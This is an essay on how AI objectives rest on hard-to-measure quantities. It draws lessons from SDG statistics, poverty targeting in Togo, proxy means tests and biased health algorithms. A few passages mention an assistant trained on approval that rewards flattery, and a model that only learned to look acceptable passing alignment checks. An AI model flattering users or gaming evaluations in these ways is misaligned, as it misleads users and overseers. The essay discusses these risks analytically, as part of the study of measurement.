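# When AI objectives depend on quantities that no one can reliably measure

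## Objectives, indicators and ground truth

An AI system's objective is whatever the people who build or use it mean it to bring about. Some objectives are easy to check. A chess program wins or loses, and a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line. But people also ask AI systems to reduce poverty, improve their users' wellbeing or be safe, and nobody can reliably measure poverty, wellbeing or safety. Developers still need something to guide the system and some way to tell whether it works. National statistical offices, the public bodies that produce or coordinate a country's official statistics, have faced a similar problem for far longer, because governments expect them to publish figures on things that are very hard to count. Their record is probably the best precedent that AI developers have.

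### Cash for the poorest households

Suppose a government wants to send cash to its poorest households and wants an AI system to pick them. The usual way to find out who is poor is a consumption survey, in which interviewers ask a sample of households what they ate, bought and grew over a recent period and put a money value on each household's total. Like many others, this country has not run one for years. The World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis* (2026) calls such surveys the gold standard, but low-income countries produce one only about every seven years. According to the Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026), the latest poverty survey is more than five years old in six out of ten low- and middle-income economies.

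The instruction "find the poorest" runs four things together:

- The **objective** is what the government wants to happen: money reaches the households in most need, and they live better for it.
- The **construct** is poverty, an abstract quantity that people infer from observations and cannot read off directly.
- The **indicator** is a defined statistic for tracking the goal, say the share of people who consume less than US$1.90 a day.
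- The **training signal** is the number that the learning algorithm works to improve. Here it might be the gap between the consumption that the model predicts for a household in the old survey and the consumption that the interviewers wrote down.

One can easily improve without another improving. A model can get better at predicting consumption while no household receives any money. The indicator can fall because the programme lifted people from just under the poverty line to just over it and gave nothing to those far below. Poverty itself can fall after a good harvest, with no help from the programme.

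The gap between signal and objective has already caused problems in real programmes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which institutions bought or built a predictive model, judged it by its accuracy, and then saw little change in the outcome they cared about. Wisconsin schools used an early warning system to flag pupils at risk of dropping out, and an observational study suggested that it had little or no effect on how the pupils fared.

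The nearest real counterpart to the cash case is Novissi, an emergency programme launched by Togo in April 2020 that paid roughly US$10 at a time. Togo had better data than the imagined country because it had run a national household survey in 2018 and 2019, but that survey reached only a small fraction of households, and the government had no register of who was poor. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped extend the programme to rural areas. They used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the poorest districts. Then they surveyed a sample of mobile phone subscribers, matched the answers to their phone records, and trained a model to predict poverty from phone use alone. The budget covered 29 per cent of people in the eligible areas, so the model had to rank them.

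Aiken and colleagues state the government's objective in two slightly different ways. They first describe one of its aims as reaching the poorest mobile subscribers in the poorest regions, but elsewhere in the paper the aim is to reach the poorest people in the country. Only the second aim includes households without a phone, which Novissi could not pay because it sent payments by phone.

### How developers point a system at an objective

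Developers cannot install an objective in a system directly, so they use indirect methods and hope for the same effect. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes the standard failure, in which the objective function (the mathematical statement of what the system should optimise) leaves out part of the true objective.

The simplest method is a reward, a number that the system receives after it acts. Training adjusts the system so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. For the cash programme, the reward might be the drop in poverty in each district a year later, but someone would have to measure that drop.

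Where no such number exists, developers often ask people to judge which of two outputs is better. They fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the system to score well on the predictions. In the cash case, the judges might be caseworkers who read two household files and say which family is poorer. The reward model gives developers a signal whenever they want one, at almost no cost, but that signal is a prediction of people's opinions, so it matters whose opinions were collected. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, recall that the team that trained a version of GPT-3 this way relied on 40 contractors and warned that these people did not represent everyone the model would affect.

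A capable language model can act on the written instruction "find the poorest 29 per cent of households and treat them fairly" without anybody supplying a number, but success still has to be assessed at other stages. The model follows instructions because its developers rewarded what their judges took for compliance. While it works, it has to decide what counts as evidence of poverty. When the government receives the list, it cannot tell whether the list is good without visiting some of the households.

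### Ground truth

The term "ground truth" comes from checking a place in person, and remote sensing specialists have used it since the 1960s for measurements made on the ground, as opposed to readings of an image taken from above. In machine learning it came to mean the reference answers developers use to train and score a model. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* describes the usual method for estimating poverty, in which researchers match satellite or phone data to a survey-based ground truth, train a model on the matched data, and apply it in regions where no ground truth exists.

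Calling a survey figure "ground truth" claims too much, because the figure is the result of a procedure that somebody chose. "There is no true value of anything," the American statistician W. Edwards Deming wrote in a foreword quoted in Quality Digest's *Shewhart Deming and Data*. In his view, even the number of people living in Detroit has no true value, only the figure that a master method of counting produces.

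In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), Deming asked what "50 per cent wool" means on a blanket's label. It could mean half by weight at a given humidity, half on average over a month's production, or half in every piece the size of a coin. A blanket with wool in the bottom half and something else in the top half might also qualify. The label has no definite meaning until someone specifies the test, the number of samples and the permitted variation, and Deming thought the same of "safe", "polluted" and "unemployed". He called the remedy an operational definition, which the Deming Institute describes as an agreed procedure for turning a concept into a measurement.

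Measuring poverty raises the same sort of question. Statisticians must decide how many days of spending to ask people to recall, whether living in a house one owns counts as consuming rent, and whether a small child counts as a whole person. Careful statisticians can answer differently and get different poverty rates. So ground truth, in the sense that matters for AI objectives, is the value given by the best measurement procedure one would defend, which is much better than a guess but well short of ultimate truth.

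The choice of procedure can determine how good a system appears to be. Högberg and colleagues describe investigators who trained a model to classify the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74 per cent accuracy. When they merged the types into five and retrained the model, accuracy rose to 92 per cent. Neither set of types is right for every purpose. Five types might be enough for planning a rover landing, or the planner might badly need a distinction that was lost in the merger.

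Togo is a sharper example because a single paper uses two ground truths. For the rural programme, Aiken and colleagues could not collect consumption data over the phone, so they used a proxy means test, a formula that estimates how well off a household is from a few easily reported characteristics. It captured roughly 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. For a simulated nationwide programme they had the 2018–19 survey, so they could use consumption itself as the ground truth. There, a proxy means test was one of the methods being evaluated, and it found 63 per cent of the poorest 29 per cent, missing more than a third of them. The same kind of measurement can therefore be the ground truth in one exercise and a method under test in another.

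Högberg and colleagues go further and conclude that the making of a ground truth is subjective. This conclusion is stronger than their examples require. People choose the procedure, but they can also carry it out badly, and others can detect the errors. Interviewers may skip remote villages or respondents may forget meals, and a second team that repeats the count may get a different number. The examples do show that a claim such as "92 per cent accurate" is incomplete without the procedure that produced the reference answers.

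### The offices that have to publish anyway

In 2015 the 193 member states of the United Nations adopted the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals with 169 targets that range from ending poverty to reducing corruption. As of November 2025, 234 indicators were used to track them. National statistical offices supply much of the data from censuses, household surveys and administrative records. Each indicator also has a custodian agency, an international body such as the Food and Agriculture Organization or UN Women. Custodian agencies develop the method, compile figures that are comparable between countries, check their estimates with the countries concerned, and produce regional and global totals. *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), a review by the expert group that oversees the indicators (IAEG-SDGs), describes this division of labour and the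 friction it caused at first.

Governments negotiated the goals and targets as a political package, consulted statisticians late, and did not renegotiate the package when work on the indicators began. The statisticians had to find ways to measure what the politicians had already promised. A developer whose employer has announced an assistant that is "good for people" is in much the same position.

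The comparison is weak in one respect, because a statistical office mostly reports. Its poverty rate comes out once a year or less, and ministers may ignore it. A training run repeatedly adjusts a system against its signal, so any flaw in the signal directly affects the system's behaviour. Official statistics can therefore teach more about measuring than about optimising hard against a measure. The difference is one of degree, since IAEG-SDGs found that indicators guide attention and shape policy once they exist.

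Algorithms already work from these figures. Policy Priority Inference, a computer model developed by Omar Guerrero and Gonzalo Castañeda, reasons about government budgets from development indicators. Guerrero and Castañeda (2020), in *Policy priority inference*, simulate a central government that divides money among policy issues. Each issue has an official in charge, who may waste or pocket part of the money, and the government moves funds when it detects misuse. Progress on one issue also spills over to others. The spillover that indicator $j$ receives in period $t$ is

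$$S_{j,t}=\sum_i \Delta I_{i,t-1}\,A_{ij}$$

where $\Delta I_{i,t-1}$ is the previous period's change in indicator $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is the estimated strength of the link from $i$ to $j$, negative where progress on one sets back the other.

For Mexico, Guerrero and Castañeda gathered 141 indicators covering 2006 to 2016, adding other sources because the official SDG series had too many gaps. They ran the simulation from the 2006 values until every indicator reached its 2016 value, repeated this many times, and took the average pattern of spending as an estimate of the government's priorities. Building statistical capacity ranked highest and fighting organised crime lowest, which they find consistent with what academics and commentators had observed. This is a weak check, but they had no record of spending by indicator to compare the estimate with.

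The program needs a target for every indicator to represent the simulated government's goals. For past years, it assumes that the target was the value the indicator reached. Guerrero and Castañeda (2019) made the same assumption in *Quantifying the Coherence of Development Policy Priorities* and called it "not ideal". The 2020 paper rightly concludes that the exercise cannot grade past Mexican governments, because nobody knows their true goals.

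For future goals, the two researchers could use Mexico's National Development Plan for 2019–2024, but only 67 of its 234 objectives have a concrete indicator. Where an indicator in the data had no counterpart in the plan, they assigned it the average growth rate of the plan's indicators under the same SDG. They are open about all this, and it is hard to see what else they could have done. Still, the model now contains numerical goals that no official stated, and someone who receives only the recommended budget would struggle to notice. In *Government Expenditure and Sustainable Development Prioritization*, Guerrero and Castañeda (2023) report that the governments of Mexico and Colombia, the UN Development Programme and Britain's Office for National Statistics are among those that have worked with the model.

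### An assistant and a developer

Two more cases raise difficulties that the cash programme does not. In one, a company tells its AI assistant to serve each user's long-term wellbeing. The objective is that the user's life goes better over the years, and the construct is wellbeing. An indicator might be the user's answer to a question about life satisfaction, asked twice a year. The training signal is likely to be much quicker, such as a thumbs-up after a reply or a reward model's prediction of one. This signal can reward replies that don't serve the user's wellbeing, because a user may approve of flattery and resent advice to see a doctor.

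Liu and colleagues make the same distinction for public programmes, between short-term outcomes that an organisation can measure and the longer-term goals behind them. The government in the cash case could at least send out interviewers next month. The company would have to wait ten years to see how the next decade of someone's life goes, and it cannot observe how that person would have fared without the assistant. The user and their doctor may also disagree about what counts as faring well.

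In the other case, a developer has trained a new model and must judge whether it is aligned, roughly whether it acts as people intend and value, including in situations that nobody tested. LaCroix objects that the question is incomplete until it specifies for whom the model should be aligned, to what degree and by what standard, which is the same problem as with Deming's blanket. Suppose the developer settles all that. The construct is alignment, and an indicator might be the share of test scenarios in which the model misbehaves. The training signal was the approval of human judges or of a reward model fitted to their judgments. The developer can add other evidence and form an overall safety assessment, but much of that evidence also depends on people finding the model's behaviour acceptable, so a model that had only learned to look acceptable could pass for an aligned one.

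The developer also has no equivalent of the consumption survey, a slow and expensive procedure to run on a few cases and defend as the truth, and so may have got everything right without being able to know it. LaCroix points out that even a perfectly specified objective leaves an alignment problem if the people in charge cannot monitor or verify what the system does.

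## Four ways a quantity can lack a measurement

The government with cash to hand out, the company with an assistant and the developer with a new model all lack a measurement, but for different reasons. The government knows how to measure consumption but has not paid for a survey, so more interviewers would solve its problem. They would barely help the company, which has not decided what it means by wellbeing. Anyone who sets an AI objective should therefore find out what is missing before trying to supply it.

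A quantity may lack a measurement because people don't agree on what it is. They may agree on a definition but have no method for measuring it. They may have a method but no data. Or the data may arrive only after the decision they were needed for, or only if somebody risks the harm being measured.

### What is missing and what would help

Under the SDG framework, countries are asked to break their figures down by characteristics such as ethnicity and migratory status. IAEG-SDGs reports that there is still no internationally agreed standard for some population groups, including undocumented migrants and national minorities. If one office counts minorities by language and another by descent, their results won't be comparable even if both censuses are flawless. An AI company has the same problem when it asks raters whether replies are "good for the user", because raters can interpret the phrase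 differently. Hiring ten times as many raters would give the company a more precise average, but the raters would still be answering different questions. People with the standing to do so need to decide what the phrase means, and that decision can turn into a political fight.

Deaths in armed conflict are easier to define, at least roughly, but they are hard to count when registry offices have shut and the warring parties have reasons to hide the dead. Statisticians lacked a method, and IAEG-SDGs lists the development of one among the achievements of the SDG period. Similarly, an AI developer might define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model internally represents as true. That definition is clear enough to work with, but specialists have no agreed procedure for establishing what a model represents as true. To close this kind of gap, researchers have to propose a procedure,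 test it on cases where they already know the answer, and persuade others to adopt it.

Sometimes there is a method for measuring a quantity but not enough data. SDG indicator 2.4.1 is the share of a country's farmland under productive and sustainable agriculture. Its method scores each farm on 11 attributes, from soil health to decent employment, and Gennari (2019) describes the process of agreeing on it as long and arduous. Countries first reported on the indicator in 2023. *FAO proposal for a proxy of SDG indicator 2.4.1* (Bizier, 2023) reports that 42 of them sent partial data and only two sent enough to compute it. Bizier, a statistician at the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), blames infrequent farm surveys, a shortage of money and skills for adding the extra questions, and the lack of any other data source. A hospital that wants to know how often a model gives correct advice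 on drug doses may have the same problem if specialists could check a random thousand answers next month but nobody has paid them to. Solving this problem takes money, staff and legal access to records rather than a better definition.

In the remaining case, the outcome can't be measured until something happens that would be too dangerous to bring about as a test. Another SDG indicator is the number of deaths and missing people from disasters per 100,000 population. A government that has built a sea wall finds out how well it works when a flood comes, and a low death count in calm years is little evidence either way. A developer who wants to know whether a model would abuse control over a power grid has the same problem, because the direct test is to give the model that control. More effort to measure the outcome itself is mostly wasted in such cases. The developer has to use earlier signs,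 small trials and simulations, and decide how much to risk on that evidence.

A quantity can have several of these problems at once, and then the order of fixing them matters. An office that collects data before anyone has agreed on a definition may have to throw the data away.

### How official statisticians grade the gaps

Since 2016 the SDG expert group has sorted its indicators in roughly this way. IAEG-SDGs' *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* (2026) gives the criteria for the two tiers still in use, and the group's review of the past decade gives those for the one that has emptied:

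- **Tier I:** the indicator is conceptually clear and has an internationally established methodology with standards available. Countries also produce data on it regularly, covering at least 50 per cent of countries, and 50 per cent of the population, in each region to which it applies.
- **Tier II:** the indicator is equally clear and has a methodology and standards, but countries do not regularly produce the data.
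- **Tier III:** no internationally established methodology or standards exist yet, though somebody is developing or testing them, or will.

Tier II covers quantities that have a method but little or no data. Tier III combines quantities that lack a method with those that lack a definition, although the two need different work. No tier covers data that come too late to be useful, such as data on disaster deaths that could meet every Tier I criterion but arrive after the disaster.

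The counts have changed a great deal. A multi-tier indicator is one whose components belong to different tiers.

| | Tier I | Tier II | Tier III | Multi-tier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At adoption | 83 | 59 | 83 | 5 | 230 |
| December 2019 | 116 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 232 |
| March 2026 | 165 | 61 | 0 | 8 | 234 |

Tier III was empty by March 2020, but only partly because methods had matured. The United Nations' *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2019) records that the group moved 22 indicators out of Tier III for that reason during 2019, leaving 20 in December. Three of these were nearly ready. For the other 17, work had stalled or no agency had taken responsibility, so the group proposed to replace, revise or delete them. Any new indicator had to have an agreed method and available data already. The UN Statistical Commission, the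 annual meeting of the world's chief statisticians, approved the package the following March, as IISD's *UN Statistical Commission Adopts 36 Changes to SDG Indicators* (2020) reports.

So some indicators left Tier III because statisticians had learned to measure them, and others because the group stopped trying. The 17 stalled indicators equal about a fifth of the original 83, which suggests that most of the progress was real. But for target 11.c, on helping the least developed countries put up sustainable buildings with local materials, the group found no workable substitute and left the target with no indicator. The target now has an indicator again, but the global database held no data for it in October 2025, according to the United Nations' *Joint report of the Inter-agency and Expert Group* (2025).

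An indicator moves from Tier III to Tier II when an international body accepts a procedure for measuring it, but the resulting number may not capture the concept, and no one may have used the procedure. Indicator 2.4.1 had an agreed method by 2019, but only two countries had complete data four years later. An indicator moves from Tier II to Tier I when enough countries collect the data. Up to half the countries in a region may still have none, and IAEG-SDGs cautions that a country's data availability may not match the global tier. Indicators can also lose Tier I status. In its 2019 review, the group found that three Tier I indicators no longer had enough data and should drop to Tier II.

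If every large developer ran an AI safety test by a published protocol and reported the results on time, the test would qualify for something like Tier I, even if it were a poor test of safety.

Even by the group's own standard, the gaps are large. Almost 70 per cent of indicators have good coverage, but IAEG-SDGs found far less trend data, meaning at least two data points since 2015, the minimum for seeing any change. Trend coverage is below 30 per cent for gender equality, cities, climate action, and peace and justice. For the gender indicators, availability was only 57.4 per cent even when a single data point from any year counted. A 2023 estimate found sufficient country-level data for about 55 per cent of all indicators, and data on disability are sparser still. Many of the more complex indicators have data gaps or rely on proxies, and custodian agencies fill some gaps with modelled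 figures. Rich countries have milder versions of the same problems. The OECD's *Mind the SDG data gaps* (2025) lists outdated data and inconsistent definitions of targets among those its members still have.

### Targets first, measures later

Many of these gaps arose because governments fixed the targets before the measures. Between 2012 and 2015, statisticians wrote 29 briefing notes asking the negotiators for targets with numbers and dates wherever possible. In early 2015, 70 national offices hurriedly assessed 304 provisional indicators. According to IAEG-SDGs, most of this work was voluntary or done at short notice, and it had little influence on the decisions. The expert group then had nine months to produce a complete framework. It hoped for one indicator per target but gave up because many targets combined several aims. The group cites a 2020 count that found only about 30 per cent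 of the targets state an explicit numerical level to reach.

When a target has no number, somebody has to supply one later. The United Nations' *Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (2026) explains how its analysts grade progress. Where a data series has a target value for 2030, they extend the trend so far to that year and calculate what share of the intended distance it will cover:

$$CR=\frac{\hat v_{2030}-v_b}{v_{2030}-v_b}$$

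Here $v_b$ is the baseline value, usually from 2015, $\hat v_{2030}$ is the extrapolated value and $v_{2030}$ is the target. A ratio of 0.95 or more counts as on track. Where there is no target value, the analysts use only the average yearly rate of change and count 2 per cent a year in the right direction as on track.

That rule is simple and public, but governments never negotiated it as a goal, and it can be very lenient. Two per cent a year compounds to about 35 per cent over 15 years, so a service that reached 3 per cent of people in 2015 and was heading for just over 4 per cent in 2030 would pass. The analysts know the rule's limits and sometimes overrule it. Target 2.5, on the genetic diversity of crops and livestock, scored 5, the top grade, under the rule, but they lowered it to 4 because the custodian agency's experts thought the world was still far from maintaining the diversity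 of farmed animals. Another 30 of the 169 targets have too little data or analysis for any grade.

If governments had adopted only targets they could already measure, they would probably have excluded conflict deaths, and statisticians would have had less reason to develop a method for counting them. The worse mistake was probably treating the targets as fixed once the measurement work began to expose their problems.

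AI companies also often choose an objective before they have a way to measure it, at least in public. Inside a company, the measurement can come first. Engineers already have thumbs-up clicks, so they train on those, and in practice the objective becomes whatever earns clicks. Neither order is safe by itself. A company can revise its objective more easily than 193 governments can revise theirs, although it may not want to after the launch.

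The UN can print "insufficient data" beside 30 targets and publish the rest, but reward-based training needs a score for each output the system learns from. Any part of the objective that nobody can measure is therefore either replaced by a proxy or left out, and the finished system has no label showing which happened.

### The three cases again

The cash programme mostly lacks data. A minister could settle the remaining definitions in a week, and a new survey would be expensive but ordinary. Results on whether the payments helped will come too late for the first round but in time for the next.

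The first problem with the assistant is defining what to measure. If the company settles on life satisfaction, it has a method and fairly cheap data, and it could test the assistant's effect by withholding it from a random group. But it can't measure long-term effects in time to use them, because it will have replaced the assistant many times before ten-year results arrive. It therefore has to look for early signs that predict later satisfaction and accept that the link may be weak.

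Alignment is in the worst position because it lacks both an agreed definition and a trusted method, and some of the most informative evidence would come only from letting the model do harm. Raw data are plentiful, since a developer can generate millions of test transcripts. Running more tests would not supply the missing definition or method, though having so much data makes it tempting to treat alignment as a data problem.

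### Whether effort is enough

One objection to this fourfold scheme is that people can measure anything well enough if they try. The history of Tier III is good evidence for this view. Statisticians went from 83 indicators without a method to none in about four years, under deadline and without most of the extra money they had expected. The United Nations' *SDG monitoring in the AI era* (2026) adds that the share of indicators with good country coverage has more than doubled since the start, and that the database has grown from about 330,000 records to 3.2 million. Most of the 83 quantities that lacked a method in 2016 turned out to be measurable.

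The optimist is largely right about methods but much less so about data. The UN's 2026 progress assessment still used a proxy for indicator 2.4.1, years after experts had agreed how to measure it. The goals with the weakest trend data still have weak data after a decade of effort. IAEG-SDGs attributes the gaps to missing sources, legal obstacles, low priority and the sensitivity of some topics, and better methods remove few of these causes. No amount of work can produce next decade's data this year, either. "Well enough" also depends on the use. Two data points in ten years may be adequate for a global progress chart but useless for training an AI system.

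There is another weakness in the objection. It treats measurement as something people achieve once, when somebody has to keep paying for it.

### The Demographic and Health Surveys

For four decades the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) were the closest thing many poor countries had to ground truth on births, child deaths, contraception and disease. *Written evidence* to a British parliamentary committee (Abdel Ghany, 2026) reports that the programme conducted more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries between 1984 and 2025, using standard questionnaires that made the results comparable. The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) provided most of the money and the American company ICF ran the programme. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* notes that the surveys also provided an independent check on official records.

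Early in 2025 the US government cancelled the contract, which was worth about US$237 million and was due to run until 2029. The decision affected roughly 60 planned surveys, including work already in progress in 25 countries. For about half a year, registered users could still reach the old data on the website, but nobody could request access for a new project.

Many UN statistics depended on this one programme. The United Nations' *Funding data and statistics* (2025) counts 39 SDG indicators that have used DHS data since 2015. For two of them, on contraceptive use and on experiences of sexual violence, the surveys supplied 70 per cent of all data points. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports that, in the UN's population estimates, the DHS accounted for 57 per cent of the data on under-five mortality in the least developed countries.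 "We would really have almost no data for certain countries without the DHS," said John Wilmoth, director of the UN Population Division.

The cut left the definitions and methods intact but reduced the flow of new data, and that kind of loss is slow to show. The United Nations report on the SDG expert group's November 2025 tier review listed four promotions to Tier I and no demotions, probably because surveys from before the cut still count. A model trained on DHS answers can likewise keep producing estimates at the usual rate while the surveys that could expose its errors grow older. The same thing happens when an AI developer ends expert review of a system's outputs but keeps using a reward model fitted to the experts' old judgements.

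The surveys have partly recovered. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave ICF an emergency grant of US$39 million that lasts until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added US$4 million. PRB reports that by May 2026 the programme had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way. But its scope is narrower. The emergency money pays for completing interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries, and Abdel Ghany found that training for national staff and research on methods had stopped, and that no governance structure was in place at the end of August 2026.

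Other donors may not fill the gap. Official aid fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, the largest annual drop on record according to the United Nations. More than 90 per cent of the household surveys that low-income countries had planned for 2024 and 2025 relied on outside money. The cuts interrupted surveys that were a main source of data on child deaths, so the effects of the cuts are now harder to judge. A UN task force plans to propose long-term solutions in March 2027, fifteen months before the Gates grant runs out.

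## Choosing a proxy

A proxy is a quantity that people can measure and use in place of one that they can't. For example, officials without a recent survey use a family's roof material, phone bills and years of schooling in place of its consumption, because these are easier to observe. Proxies are easy to confuse with noisy measurements, imputed values and components of the goal, which matters because each has different faults.

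A noisy measurement is a measurement of the right quantity, with errors. For example, a mother who lists what her household ate last week will forget some meals and count others twice. If such errors are as often too high as too low, asking more mothers brings the average closer to the truth. Repeating a proxy measurement doesn't remove the gap between the proxy and the quantity it stands for. If an interviewer uses the condition of a roof as a proxy for how much a household eats, inspecting the roof a hundred times only gives more information about the roof.

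An imputed value is an estimate entered in place of a missing measurement. It differs from a proxy mostly in how it is used. Suppose a statistician predicts the consumption of 200 households that were out when the interviewer called. Adding the predictions to the survey file is imputation. The government uses the same predictions as a proxy if it decides which households to pay based on them and never measures their consumption.

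A component of the goal is something people want for its own sake, though it isn't all they want. Children's meals are part of a family's standard of living, so a programme that adds meals has done some good even if it changes nothing else. Phone calls may rise with income, but a programme that only got people to make more calls would do little to reduce poverty. Many quantities are both part of the goal and a sign of it. A tin roof, for example, keeps the rain out and is also some evidence that a family has money.

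### From an idea to a number

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025) borrows a four-level scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The background concept is everything people mean by a word such as "poverty", including where they disagree. Systematisation narrows this to an explicit definition, the systematised concept, which must explain how the idea connects to observable things. Operationalisation turns the definition into an instrument, such as a questionnaire, a scoring rule or a classifier. Applying the instrument to cases produces the measurements.

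In the cash programme, the background concept might include hunger, debt, bad housing and shame. The systematised concept might be low consumption per person. The instrument could be a formula that scores each household on the list using facts about the house and its contents, and the measurements are those scores.

A proxy can go wrong at any of these steps. If officials define poverty as low consumption when the families in most trouble are those with crushing debts, the definition is at fault, and a better formula will only find the wrong families more reliably. If the definition is fine but the formula gives too much weight to owning a radio, better data can correct the formula. A sound formula can also fail if analysts fitted it in coastal towns and officials then apply it to herders in the north.

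Wallach and colleagues want the definition written down separately, partly so that more people can argue about it. A farmer who can't interpret a table of regression weights can still say whether debt should count as poverty. Wallach and colleagues find that machine learning researchers often skip this step and go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping by language models, define a stereotype only in general terms, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

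### Checking a number against other numbers

Construct validity is the degree to which a number captures the concept it is said to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that construct validation is involved whenever a test is meant to measure a quality that is not "operationally defined" (quoted in Branford and Kraft, *The Benchmark Trap*, 2026). No one can compare the results of such a test with the quality itself, so researchers look at how they relate to other results.

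Convergent validity means that a proxy agrees with trusted measures of the same concept or a similar one. Discriminant validity means that it does not agree too closely with measures of something else. People often forget the second check. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) report that psychologists have struggled to show that tests of social intelligence measure anything distinct, because the scores correlate highly with measures of mental alertness. Similarly, Wallach and colleagues cite work in which AI systems' scores for mathematical reasoning correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data, so the scores may partly reflect familiarity with those numbers rather than reasoning.

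Comparing instruments can also help locate a fault. If two instruments use the same definition but give different results, at least one is wrong. If they use different definitions, the disagreement is harder to interpret. When a poverty formula and the villagers' ranking identify different families as poor, the formula may be bad, or the villagers may mean something else by "poor".

Coston and colleagues warn that a second measure may have the same limitations as the first, so agreement between the two is only limited evidence that either is accurate. For example, two reward models fitted to the same raters' judgements would probably agree closely, even where the raters were wrong.

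### Roofs and phone records

The usual proxy for a household's consumption is a proxy means test. Analysts begin with a survey that did measure consumption for a sample of households. They pick facts that an interviewer can check quickly, such as the material of the walls, the number of people in the house and whether there is a television, and fit an equation of roughly this form:

$$\widehat{\ln c_i}=\beta_0+\sum_k \beta_k x_{ik}$$

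Here $c_i$ is the consumption of household $i$, each $x_{ik}$ is one of the facts about it, and the survey determines the weights $\beta_k$. All other households answer only the short questions. The formula ranks them, and the programme pays households, starting at the bottom of the ranking, until the money runs out.

The rural Togo formula captured 48 per cent of the variation in consumption, which implies a correlation of about 0.69 (the square root of 0.48) between predicted and actual consumption. If both follow a bell curve, a formula with that correlation should find about 62 per cent of the poorest 29 per cent of households, close to the 63 per cent that the test found in the nationwide simulation. A lottery for the same number of places would find about 29 per cent of them. Since the simulated programme pays as many households as there are in the target group, it pays one better-off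 household for every poor one it misses, so about 37 per cent of its payments go to households outside the target group.

Novissi had no household register, so it relied on phone records. Aiken and colleagues compared this method with others by their exclusion errors, the share of the poorest people that a method leaves out. The phone model's exclusion errors were 4 to 21 per cent lower than those of the geographic options the government was considering, which would have paid people according to where they lived. Its errors were 9 to 35 per cent higher than those of methods that need a full register of households, including proxy means tests. For example, if a proxy means test misses 37 per cent of the poorest people, a method with errors 35 per cent higher misses about half.

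A government in the first year of the pandemic could not have built a register in time, so the geographic options were the relevant alternatives to phone data. The Togo results therefore support using phone data in an emergency, but they offer little support for cancelling a register that already exists.

The rural phone model also had a weakness that did not show up in its accuracy scores. The model used phone records to predict the proxy means score, which was used to predict consumption, which was used as a measure of poverty. Each step lost information. Suppose the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the score, and the score has a correlation of 0.69 with consumption. If the phone records contain no information about consumption beyond what they contain about the score, the correlation between the model's predictions and consumption is 0.5 × 0.69, or about 0.35.

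### When costs stood in for needs

A proxy can predict very well and still measure the wrong thing. The standard example is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examines the algorithm's scores for patients at one large hospital. The developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, on the seemingly reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

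The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spent on average $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

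The instrument worked as a predictor of costs. The error was using cost as a proxy for need, and more data or a better model would not have fixed it. A convergent check exposed the error, and it was easy to run because the hospital already had records of its patients' illnesses. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to combine predicted costs with predicted health, which cut the bias by 84 per cent. The count of chronic illnesses is also a proxy, since a doctor has to diagnose an illness before it appears in the record. If Black patients see doctors less often, the true gap was probably larger than the measured one.

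Courts have a similar problem. Coston and colleagues describe models that judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers often train these models on re-arrests. Police arrest people of different races at different rates even for crimes that the groups commit about equally often, so a model may predict arrests accurately and crime quite inaccurately. Courts have no second set of records to check the model against, because nobody has a list of undetected crimes.

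When researchers cannot check a proxy directly, they can test whether it predicts a related event that other people record. Coston and colleagues describe an example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool helps staff screen reports of child abuse by predicting whether a child will be placed in foster care. Placement is a decision made by the authorities, so it is a doubtful proxy for harm. The tool's developers showed that children with high scores were also more likely to be hospitalized with an injury. This is useful evidence because hospitals record injuries independently of the screening staff. It is much weaker evidence about neglect, which can seriously harm a child without leading to an emergency department visit.

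### What AI benchmarks measure

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is the usual proxy for what an AI system can do. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. According to Branford and Kraft's summary, more than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or none at all. Slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

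A missing validation study is a reason to doubt a benchmark, but the benchmark may still be good, so Branford and Kraft go too far in concluding that many are "largely useless". A benchmark of multiplication also needs less justification than a benchmark of reasoning. The review does undermine the common habit of reading a benchmark's name as a description of what it measures. If a model gets 90 per cent on a safety benchmark whose designers never defined safety, a buyer has learned only that it did well on those questions.

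### Criteria for a choice

Every proxy has faults, and which ones are tolerable depends on the intended use. A programme that pays individual families needs a proxy that is accurate for each family. An office that only publishes a national poverty rate can accept large errors about single households if they cancel out.

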